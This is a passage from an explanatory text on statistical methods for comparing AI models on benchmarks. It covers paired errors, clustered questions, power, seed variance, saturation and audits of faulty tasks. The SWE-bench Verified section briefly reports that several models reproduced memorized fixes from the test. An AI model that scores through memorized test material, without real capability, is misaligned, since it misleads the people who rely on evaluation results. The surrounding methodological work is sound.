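Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median level of variation, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement. A one-point improvement would require 36 runs of each, because halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. These figures apply to three open models on one benchmark, and the least variable combination needed only two runs per agent to detect two points.

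### Estimating the error from published totals

Developers often publish totals without results for each question, so a reader can't do a paired comparison. Wang's rule of thumb is that the paired standard error of the difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. A reader can therefore calculate √(p(1 − p)/N) from the published score p and the number of questions N, then double it to get the approximate gap needed for significance.

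Wang explains the rule with a simple model in which both language models have the same chance of answering a given question correctly. Both are nearly always right or nearly always wrong on most questions, and a few questions fall in between. If the chance on a question is u, two independent answers disagree with probability 2u(1 − u). The average of this probability over the questions is exactly p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single score.

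At 80% accuracy, the statistical model predicts disagreement on 16% of questions, or 80 out of 500. It predicts the same for one language model run twice, because the calculation doesn't assume any difference in ability. A and B disagree on only 50 questions, so the 30 that B answered correctly and A missed are not, on their own, a sign that B has learned anything.

For A and B, the rule gives a standard error of 1.8 points, somewhat above the true paired figure of 1.4, and a threshold of about 3.5 points. For Claude 3 Opus's lead of 0.4 points over GPT-4 on MMLU, it gives a standard error of about 0.29 points and a z-score of 1.4. A gap that small could easily be chance, even with more than 14,000 questions. The rule works less well on multiple-choice tests where the models are close to guessing, because their errors are then nearly independent and the larger, unpaired standard error is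 more accurate.

Wang uses HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks, to show how much the method matters. The figures are for models that score about 50%:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per task | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per task | 4 points | 8 points |
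| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing the results and averaging repeated answers lets an evaluator detect a gap roughly a quarter the size of the one needed without either method. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gave unpaired intervals of around 7 points for HumanEval, and by that standard many of the differences in its table were too small to distinguish from chance. Opus's 18-point lead over GPT-4 on the same benchmark far exceeds even the 11-point threshold.

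### Questions that come in groups

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, but in many benchmarks several questions are about the same passage or are translations of the same problem. An error in interpreting a passage will probably cause a model to get several questions wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller recalculated standard errors for Anthropic models to account for this. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 2,500 questions made by translating 250 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage, and its standard error rose much less, from 0.46 to 0.51.

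Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect directly with GSM-Symbolic, the template-based benchmark by Mirzadeh's group. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The effect was smaller for SWE-bench Verified, which takes its 500 tasks from 12 software projects. The standard deviation was 7.1 points for 40 tasks drawn at random and 9.0 points for 40 tasks from two projects.

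The textbook correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. In a paired comparison, these results are the per-question differences between the models. If the 500 questions in the running example came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.2 between differences in the same group, the variance would grow by a factor of 1.8. The standard error of B's lead would rise from 1.4 points to 1.9, and the z-score would fall to about 1.1.

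This correction needs a reliable estimate of ρ, which a benchmark with very few groups cannot provide. When Qiu estimated the error by resampling whole templates, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates, compared with 51% when the groups were ignored. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from earlier results on the same benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, ten public submissions were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new submission.

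From here on, the example assumes that the 500 questions are independent.

### Small tests

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual confidence interval fails on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. With few results, the approximation can be poor. The formula also calculates the standard error from the observed score, so if a model scores near 100% by luck, its score will look very precise.

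In the extreme case of a perfect score, such as 30 out of 30 on a competition exam, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if we could be sure the model would never miss such a question. In simulations with 100 questions and a known true accuracy, nominal 95% intervals contained that accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results many times, also did badly.

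Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacement intervals for a single score. The Wilson interval includes every accuracy under which the observed score would not be surprising, with the standard error calculated separately for each accuracy. For 30 correct answers out of 30, it runs from 89% to 100%. The Bayesian interval is calculated by treating all accuracies as equally probable, then updating on the results. For the same 30 answers, it is almost identical. Standard statistical software can calculate either interval in a line or two of code.

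For paired comparisons on small tests, they found that only their Bayesian method gave intervals of the right width, and they provide code for it. The sign test is also safe to use with few questions, but it has little power to detect a difference. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of AI agents, points out that the test needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to reach significance. Five are not enough because five coin flips all land the same way 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. On a 60-task benchmark, a gain therefore has to be at least ten percentage points to be significant.

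The choice of formula makes little difference for A and B. The Wilson interval for A's score runs from 76.3% to 83.3%, against 76.5% to 83.5% from the usual formula. Specialists disagree about how many questions the normal approximation needs. Wang considers it adequate above about 100, but Bowyer and colleagues still find it too optimistic there. Their simulations suggest that the error at that size is modest, and ignoring groups of related questions can cause a much larger one.

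### How many questions a two-point gain requires

An evaluator can work out in advance whether a benchmark is large enough to detect a given gain. Statistical power is the probability that a real effect of a given size will produce a significant result, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors above zero. For 80% of results to clear it, the true gain must be a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. The gain must therefore be 2.8 standard errors in all, which gives the number of questions:

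N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired difference / gain²

If the models disagree on 10% of questions and the true gain is two points, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0996/0.0004, or about 1,950 questions. The benchmark in the example has 500, so if B really is two points better, the comparison has only a 29% chance of producing a significant result.

Miller's own example, with a three-point gain and slightly higher variance, requires 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. *Music I Care About* (2026), which introduces a music perception benchmark, used simulations to find the smallest gap the benchmark could reliably detect. That gap was 6 points with 300 questions and 2 points with 1,500.

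Sampling several answers per question can partly compensate for having too few questions. In another of Miller's examples, on a benchmark with 198 questions (the size of GPQA-Diamond), sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. For A and B, if four-fifths of the variance is prediction noise, ten answers per question would reduce the number of questions needed from 1,950 to about 550.

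### What an insignificant gain means

B's gain is not significant, but this is poor evidence that B has not improved, because the test had only a 29% chance of detecting a real two-point gain. The 60-task comparison in *Consistency Is Not Correction* had only about an 8% chance of detecting even a real five-point gain.

The confidence interval is more informative than the result of the significance test. The interval for B's lead runs from −0.8 to +4.8 points, so the results are compatible with a slight decline, no change, or a gain more than twice as large as the one observed. If we assume no initial preference between the models and consider only the 50 questions on which they disagree, there is still about a 92% probability that B is better. That may be enough to choose B over A if they cost the same.

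To show that two models perform equally well, an evaluator has to choose in advance the largest difference that would be negligible, then show that the plausible range lies within that margin. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) treated two conditions as equivalent only if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within five points of zero. The 90% interval for B's lead runs from −0.3 to +4.3 points, so A and B would pass as equivalent under that standard. The result would be useless here because the disputed gain is only two points, well within the five-point margin.

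Low power also exaggerates the gains that reach significance. With a standard error of 1.4 points, only an observed lead of about 2.8 points or more is significant, so if the true gain is two points, every significant result in B's favour overstates it.

### Choosing the best of many results

The calculations so far assume that the developer compared A and B once. Developers usually run many benchmarks, and if they choose which results to report after seeing them, the usual p-values no longer apply.

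Suppose A and B are equally good at everything and the developer tests both on 20 benchmarks. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no significant difference. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. On average, half of these false alarms would favour A, so the chance of at least one significant gain for B is about 40%. A single significant gain out of 20 is therefore weak evidence that B is better.

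The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 p-values must be at most 0.0025. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the speed and efficiency of their code, applied Holm's method to all 78 pairs of models on each measure. Without it, about four pairs would have appeared to differ on each measure even if all the models were equal.

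Corrections reduce statistical power, so using one where it doesn't fit can hide a real effect, as Chan argued about OpenAI's biological-risk study. If the developer names one benchmark as the main test before running any, the result on that benchmark needs no correction.

Selection can also happen before the comparison, when a developer chooses among checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. If ten checkpoints are equally good and the developer releases the one with the highest score, that score will be too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average. The relevant standard error is mostly prediction noise, since all ten answered the same questions. If prediction noise accounts for all of the 1.4-point error in the paired comparison, and A and B contribute equally, each score has a standard error of about one point. Choosing the best of ten would then add about 1.5 points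 on average, or three-quarters of B's lead.

The remedy is to discard the score used to select the checkpoint and run that checkpoint again. A fresh run on the same questions removes the advantage the checkpoint got from lucky answers. New questions also remove any advantage it got from happening to suit the old ones.

Several benchmarks can also strengthen a case if the developer counts all the benchmarks it ran. Wang suggests combining the z-scores. With equal weights, this means adding them and dividing by the square root of the number of benchmarks. If B led A with a z-score of 1.4 on each of four independent benchmarks, no single result would be significant, but the combined z-score would be 2.8, with a p-value of about 0.005. This calculation would not be valid if the developer had picked those four as the best results out of 20.

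## Separating a better method from a lucky training run

The calculations so far compare model A with one particular model B. Suppose B's developer repeats the reinforcement learning from model A twice more, changing only the training seed. B scores 82.0% on the 500 questions, and the two new models score 81.2% and 80.4%. The developer released B and reported its score.

A customer choosing between A and the released B can still ignore the other two runs. But the developer also says that its training method improves models, and each finished model is only one observation of that method. Testing the released B on 10,000 more questions would measure that model very precisely without adding another observation of the method.

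### Three kinds of variation

| What varies | How to measure it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | Test one finished model several times | Would this model score the same again? |
| Checkpoints | Test the last several saved copies from one training run | Did the score depend on the step at which training stopped? |
| Training seeds | Repeat the training with new seeds | Would the method give a similar gain again? |

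People easily use the wrong one because the first two take much less compute to measure. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook on training with one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) warns that only the spread between separate training runs can show how many runs a claim needs.

Some claims need only one run. Verma's example is a technique for generating text faster, whose benefit was steady across many prompts and several temperatures. A two-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning needs more than one, because the training is the main source of uncertainty. Verma also describes a result that failed to reproduce because a software library had changed, so a researcher should rule out software changes before attributing a failed reproduction to the seed.

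### How many runs a gain requires

Suppose a researcher trains n models with an old method and n with a new one. Each method is one "arm" of the comparison. Let s be the standard deviation between runs of the same method, and d the true gain. The average of n runs has a variance of s²/n, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2s²/n. As with the number of questions, an 80% chance of a significant result requires a true gain of 2.8 standard errors. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2s²/n) and solving for n gives:

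n = 2s²(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

Verma measured an s of about 5 points, which gives the first column of results below. The other two columns use the same formula for set-ups with a smaller s.

| True gain | Runs per arm if s is 5 points | If s is 2 points | If s is 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 points | 44 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 points | about 99 | 16 | 4 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed, and so does doubling s. Verma concludes that most published small gains from reinforcement learning rest on too few runs, since papers usually report one or three. That conclusion depends heavily on s being 5 points. If s is only 1 point, a researcher needs four runs per arm to detect a two-point gain, which many groups can afford.

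The smallest numbers in the table are too optimistic, though, because the formula uses 1.96, which assumes the researcher already knows s. In practice, the researcher has to estimate s from the same few runs, which is impossible with only one run per arm. With four runs per arm, the threshold for significance rises from 1.96 standard errors to 2.45, and the chance of detecting the two-point gain is about 65%. Six runs per arm are enough to reach the 80% target.

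An estimate of s from three runs is also very rough. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about half the estimate to six times it. Three runs can therefore score close together by luck even when the training is unstable.

Reducing s can take less compute than adding runs. Verma found that s was about a third as large when the model's weights were stored as 4-bit rather than 16-bit numbers, which cut the runs needed for one comparison from 56 to six or seven. The same book retracts an earlier claim, based on a single seed, that the 4-bit version was as good as the 16-bit one.

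### How much training runs differ

Several papers report how much results varied between their own training runs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PARETORSI-GYM*, had AI agents choose data for fine-tuning small models. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SD-Search*, used reinforcement learning to train a model that looks things up before it answers. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) covers reinforcement learning for programming. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, trained models to answer questions about images.

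| Source and set-up | Seeds | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: fine-tuning, 4 billion parameters | 3 | Mostly 1 to 3 points, at most 6.9 |
| Ma and colleagues: reinforcement learning, 3 billion | 5 | 0.6 to 2.8 points on single tests, 0.8 on the average of seven |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*: reinforcement learning, 7 billion | 3 | About 0.7 to 1.0 points |
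| *Correctness vs Efficiency*: reinforcement learning, 32 billion | 3 | Up to 0.5 points |
| Xiao and colleagues: reinforcement learning, 9 billion | 3 | About 0.3 points on the average of 14 tests |

The largest figure is about 20 times the smallest, and because the number of runs needed is proportional to s squared, it requires about 400 times as many training runs. Part of the range comes from the tests. Ma's group saw its largest spread on a test with 125 questions and its smallest on one with 11,313. Averaging over many tests also reduces the spread, because some of the luck in each cancels out. Model size may matter too, judging by the two rows for programming.

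The type of training is a poor guide to how much results vary between seeds. Ma's group found that results varied slightly less with fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning, yet the most variable results in the table come from fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of Greek-language reasoning, found that repeating one fine-tuning recipe with new seeds changed the results more than any change of data or recipe did. Researchers therefore have to measure s in their own set-up, on the test they intend to report.

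If scores vary little between runs and the gain is large, a few runs can be enough. Xiao's group trained three models with its method and three with an existing method called DAPO. The new method led by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, an average of 3.15 with a 95% interval from 1.64 to 4.65. Ma's group tested its method across five seeds and found a 2.4-point lead over one competing method, with a standard deviation of 0.8 for each. That lead is also well beyond chance. Its method scored about the same as another competitor, which had learned from a much larger model (42.8% against 42.9%).

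Training both methods with the same seeds sometimes reduces the noise in their comparison, much as testing two models on the same questions does. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether language models benefit from a first stage of training on artificial strings of brackets. The researchers were able to run most configurations only once, but they trained one with three seeds. Without the extra stage, its models averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% on a set of tasks, and adding the stage raised those scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The gain varied less than the scores, so three pairs of runs were enough to establish it for that configuration.

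On a grammar test, however, the effect in the same three pairs ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so it remained unclear whether grammar scores had improved. Sharing seeds between the two arms does not always reduce this variation. In the experiment by Xiao's group, the paired gains varied slightly more than they would have if the arms had been unrelated.

The results of pre-training from scratch also vary with the seed. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions on choosing a sensible ending; 1.11 on HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks; and 2.15 on COPA, which has 100 questions about cause and effect.

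These spreads were smaller than the ordinary standard error of a single score, which was about 0.47 points for HellaSwag. All ten models answered the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions mostly cancelled out. Madaan's group pointed out that developers comparing two sets of training data can therefore detect smaller differences than the usual intervals suggest.

The figures are a poor guide to current models because the models tested were weak. They scored 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 4% on a set of school mathematics problems. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when every run used the data in the same order. HellaSwag was again among the steadier tests.

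### The three runs of model B

B's three scores average 81.2%, which is 1.2 points above A, and their standard deviation is 0.8 points. Dividing 0.8 by √3 gives a standard error of 0.46 points. With only three runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3 instead of 1.96, so the interval for the gain is about −0.8 to 3.2 points. Using 1.96 would have given 0.3 to 2.1 points and made the gain look established.

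The two-point gain the developer reported came from its best run. The average gain over three runs was 1.2 points, which is a more honest summary of the method but too uncertain to rule out no gain at all.

Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats A's 80% as exact. If four-fifths of the variance in the paired comparison is prediction noise, as assumed earlier, one test of either model has an error of about 0.9 points from randomness in the sampled answers alone. If A scored low by chance, all three gains would be inflated, and training more copies of B would not correct that. Testing A several times and averaging the scores would reduce this error.

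Given the same 0.9-point error from sampled answers, the three B models' scores differ no more than three tests of a single model would. It is quite possible that the three are equally good and that the released one got a few lucky answers. If the developer tested each model ten times, this error would fall to about 0.3 points, and any real difference between the runs would be easier to detect.

More training runs would give a better estimate of the method's average gain. Because A is one fixed model, only B needs to be retrained, and the factor of 2 drops out of the formula. If the true gain is 1.2 points and the true s is 0.8, six runs of B would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the gain, provided that A's score is accurate. To show that the method beats a rival method, the developer would have to repeat the rival's training too.

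### When the developer can train the model only once

Most developers can't afford to train a frontier model several times, but they may be able to repeat the stage that the claim is about. Olmo 3's post-training, for example, took far less time than its base training, so repeating only the post-training would be much cheaper than repeating the whole run. This would show whether the post-training works reliably on this base model, though it might still fail on another.

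The substitute for repeated training runs that takes the least compute is to test neighbouring checkpoints from a single run. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The scores spanned 1.7 points, although the model was changing very little by then. A developer who reports only the final checkpoint gets whichever of those scores training happened to stop on. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints removes much of that luck, and Heineman's group found that it consistently improved predictions of large models' results from those of small models.

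Heineman's group also trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also tended to vary more between these models. Across benchmarks, checkpoint spread explained 82% of the variation in noise from starting weights and 86% of the variation in noise from data order. The group therefore uses checkpoint spread to estimate how noisy a benchmark is without training extra models.

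This is compatible with Verma's warning against using checkpoint spread in the formula. The strong correlation means that benchmarks with more spread between checkpoints also tend to have more spread between training runs, but the two spreads can still differ in size, and the formula needs the actual size. Late checkpoints share nearly all of their training, so early luck in a run raises all of their scores and may not show up in the spread between them. The correlation also comes from pre-training at one model size, and reinforcement learning may behave differently.

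A developer can also repeat the whole comparison with smaller models, with which it is practical to run many seeds. Whether the result holds for larger models depends on the benchmark. Heineman and colleagues compared 25 sets of pre-training data and checked how often small models ranked a pair of them in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models did. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models with 150 million parameters agreed with the larger ones on 46% of pairs, no better than chance. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, they agreed on 68%.

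Agreement rose to 77% and 93% when the researchers measured the probability the model gave to a correct written answer, instead of whether it produced one. Small models rarely solve such problems, but the probability they give to a good solution can still rise or fall. This makes small experiments much more useful for choosing training data. A rise in this probability is indirect evidence for a capability claim, because the model may still be unable to produce the solution. A method that works reliably on small models may also add nothing to a model that is already strong.

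Training one model at each of several sizes, or from several starting models, tests a method more broadly than repeating one configuration. In addition to running three seeds, Xiao's group tested its method on three starting models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where it beat DAPO by 3.7, 3.3 and 3.2 points. If neither method were better and ties were impossible, three gains out of three would still happen one time in eight, so the direction of the gains alone is weak evidence. Their size is more convincing, since the seeds on one of the models differed by only about 0.3 points.

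However, all three starting models came from the Qwen family, and the group had not tested its method on models of 32 billion parameters or more. A developer who applied the method once to a much larger model and saw a three-point gain would have good reason to think the method had helped, but couldn't be sure how much of the gain came from it, because nobody would have measured s at that size.

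## Finding how much room the benchmark has left

Model B can show an improvement over model A only on questions that A sometimes gets wrong and that a capable model could get right. Few such questions remain when A already scores near the top of the benchmark. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when statistical tests cannot distinguish its top models and those models are close to the highest achievable score. If the top models are indistinguishable but still far from that score, the benchmark has stagnated.

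GPQA-Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, is a clear case of saturation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores for six models from three companies, all between 92.6% and 96.0%, a range of about seven questions. By Wang's rule of thumb, a difference between two models at this level is significant if it is at least roughly 3 points, but the best and worst of six equally good models could easily be 3.4 points apart by chance. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already called the test "clearly saturated" in May.

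FrontierMath Erdős looks more like a stagnant benchmark. Models try to prove or disprove 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the first results, from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. The benchmark has nearly all its room left, but these scores give almost no evidence about which model is better. The same questions could become informative as models get stronger.

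### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the top models cluster. Let s₁ be the best score on a benchmark, s₅ the fifth-best and m the number of questions. The calculation begins with the standard error of the gap between them:

SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by this standard error, and the index is exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the standard error.

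By default, though, m is the square root of the number of questions. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the discount keeps the largest ones from dominating the results. It makes a great difference to the answer. Suppose the best model scores 81% on 500 questions and the fifth-best scores 78%:

| Step | With the default discount | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions counted (m) | 22.4 | 500 |
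| Standard error of the gap | 12.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Gap divided by standard error (R) | 0.25 | 1.18 |
| Index | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| The paper's label | Very high saturation | Low saturation |

The same happens with real scores. The GPQA-Diamond figures above give an index of 0.93 with the discount. Without it, the index is 0.34, which is only "moderate" saturation.

The paired standard error is a better guide than either version of the label to whether a benchmark can separate two particular models. Without the discount, the three-point gap in the table counts as low saturation, although it is only 1.18 standard errors, far short of significance. With the discount, if the fifth-best model scored 75%, the index would still be 0.79, or "high", even though that six-point gap would be significant in an ordinary test on 500 questions. The index is better suited to ranking benchmarks against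 each other. Across the paper's 60 benchmarks, the rankings with and without the discount had a correlation of 0.92, but only 11 benchmarks kept the same label.

The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it treats the best score to date as the ceiling. FrontierMath Erdős has an index value of 0.78 even though its top score is 3%. A reader has to look at the score itself and find out the highest possible score.

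### Age, size and hidden questions

With the default discount, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, so Akhtar and colleagues describe nearly half as saturated. The saturated share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when they analysed all the factors together.

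Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for the saturation index includes the number of questions. Two models that score 81% and 78% get an index of 0.94 on a test with 500 questions and 0.76 on one with 10,000. The advice to build larger tests is still sound.

The most surprising result is that private tests, whose questions the public cannot see, were about as saturated as public ones, and the paper advises benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 tests were private, so the result gives little reason to think that secrecy is useless. Even if secrecy cut the true rate of saturation from a half to a quarter, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least two of the four private tests were saturated.

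Benchmarks that require written answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, which suggests that hard, carefully made questions take longer to saturate, though the paper's evidence can't rule out other explanations.

### How faulty questions lower the ceiling

If the answer key is wrong on a question, a model that answers it correctly gets no credit. When the key is wrong on 10% of a benchmark's questions, the ceiling is about 90%, and a reader who assumes it is 100% will overestimate how much room is left. The ceiling is rarely exact, because a model can match a wrong key by luck or by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

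Faulty benchmark questions are common. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. The Jais team checked 15 benchmark sets of its own and removed 5.3% of the 69,168 questions, with the share removed ranging from 0.6% to 18.2% across sets. It examined only questions that at least one strong model had missed, so it could not find faults in questions that every model passed.

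The hardest questions are especially worth checking for defects. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, started with 23,250 existing questions, and all 12 models tested got 695 of them wrong. Human reviewers found that 27.8% of those 695 were defective. The other 72% may be the questions a benchmark needs, so it would be a mistake to delete every question that all the models fail.

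Questions with no single right answer lower the ceiling even when nobody has made an error. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the saturation index to several kinds of task. Mathematics benchmarks with high saturation had top scores near 100%, while most writing benchmarks and some ambiguous question-answering sets levelled off well below that. Majumdar attributes the difference to information that the question doesn't supply, such as the reader's taste. Stagnation could produce the same pattern, so the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

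### The SWE-bench Verified audit

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faults of this kind. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the tasks.

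OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. At least 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a perfect programmer.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require a detail that the description never mentions. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function named `get_annotation`. A correct solution that gives the function another name fails immediately. In another 26, the tests cover behaviour that the description leaves out. One description reports a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check the fixes for two others. The remaining seven have other problems.

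The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, not to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. The best model scored 80.9%, which left less than three points of room rather than the 19 between its score and 100%.

Models can exceed such a ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the Django web framework had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

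OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, using up to 15 turns to elicit memorized details. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. A gain near the ceiling may therefore come from exposure to the test. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers use SWE-bench Pro.

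### The SWE-bench Pro audit

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, but its makers also drew them automatically from the history of software projects. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code for each one, and a researcher made the final judgment. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

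If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score 70%. A score of 80.3% must therefore include at least 10 points from broken tasks. That minimum is 14 points using the engineers' count of broken tasks and 8 using the agents' count.

A model can pass some broken tasks because their tests check too little, so an incomplete fix gets full credit. The engineers chose this as the main fault in tasks making up 9.4% of the benchmark. If their count of broken tasks is right, passing all of these would still leave about 5 points unexplained. Those points must come from tasks with other main faults, such as strict tests or missing requirements, where a model has to guess or already know what the tests check for.

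The broken tasks found in the audit can't account for the whole rise. Even if models passed none of them at first and all of them later, those tasks would account for only 30 of the 57 points gained, leaving at least 27 from sound tasks. Large early gains on SWE-bench Pro are therefore good evidence of progress. A two-point gain at 80% is weaker evidence because it could come entirely from broken tasks.

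### Auditing the questions that A and B answered

Suppose independent reviewers check all 500 questions in the running example and find 40 faulty ones. Twelve of these are among the 50 questions on which A and B differ, and B won eight of the twelve while A won four. Removing the faulty questions leaves B with 22 wins and 16 losses on the remaining 460, so its lead falls from 2 percentage points to 1.3.

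The standard error hardly changes, at 1.3 points, so the z-score falls from 1.4 to about 1.0 and the exact p-value rises from 0.20 to 0.42. The 95% interval is −1.3 to +3.9 points. B may still be better, but the evidence for that is weaker than before.

Faults affected 24% of the questions on which the models differed and only 6% of the others. This is plausible because two similar models can easily answer an ambiguous question differently. A fairly small number of faulty questions can therefore have a large effect on a comparison.

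If both models missed the other 28 faulty questions, the original benchmark had a ceiling of about 92%. B got 90 questions wrong, but 32 of those were faulty, so only 58 were real failures. The benchmark still has room for a better model to score higher, but only about two-thirds as much as B's score suggested.

Reviewers should decide which questions are faulty without knowing which model got them right. If B's developer checked only the questions B missed, the developer would remove some of B's losses and none of its wins. If a full audit is too much work, reviewers can check all 50 questions that only one model got right, along with a random sample of the rest.

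When many models have taken the same test, their answer patterns can help reviewers choose which questions to check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) fits a curve for each question that relates a model's overall ability to its chance of success. On a sound question, the strongest models should approach 100%. If the curve levels off well below that, the answer key may be wrong. The ranking of suspect questions improves as more varied models take the test, but a person still has to read the flagged questions.

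### Cleaning the test or keeping only its harder questions

Cleaning a benchmark usually takes less work than making a new one, and it can change the scores considerably. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, including research-level ones in Tier 4. As of October 2025, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that this share would probably level off below 70%.

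Errors in the test probably caused part of that limit. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five. In Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 12 of the 50 and removed seven. If models could not get credit for those 19, the highest possible score on the old Tier 4 was 62%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board but that the ranking of models stayed similar. As with ImageNet, the ranking was more reliable than the scores.

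*AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) points out that a cleaned test may be easier or harder than the original. Both models therefore need new scores on the same cleaned version. The review also describes an attempt to use language models to repair questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the repairs introduced new flaws in more than half of the revised questions.

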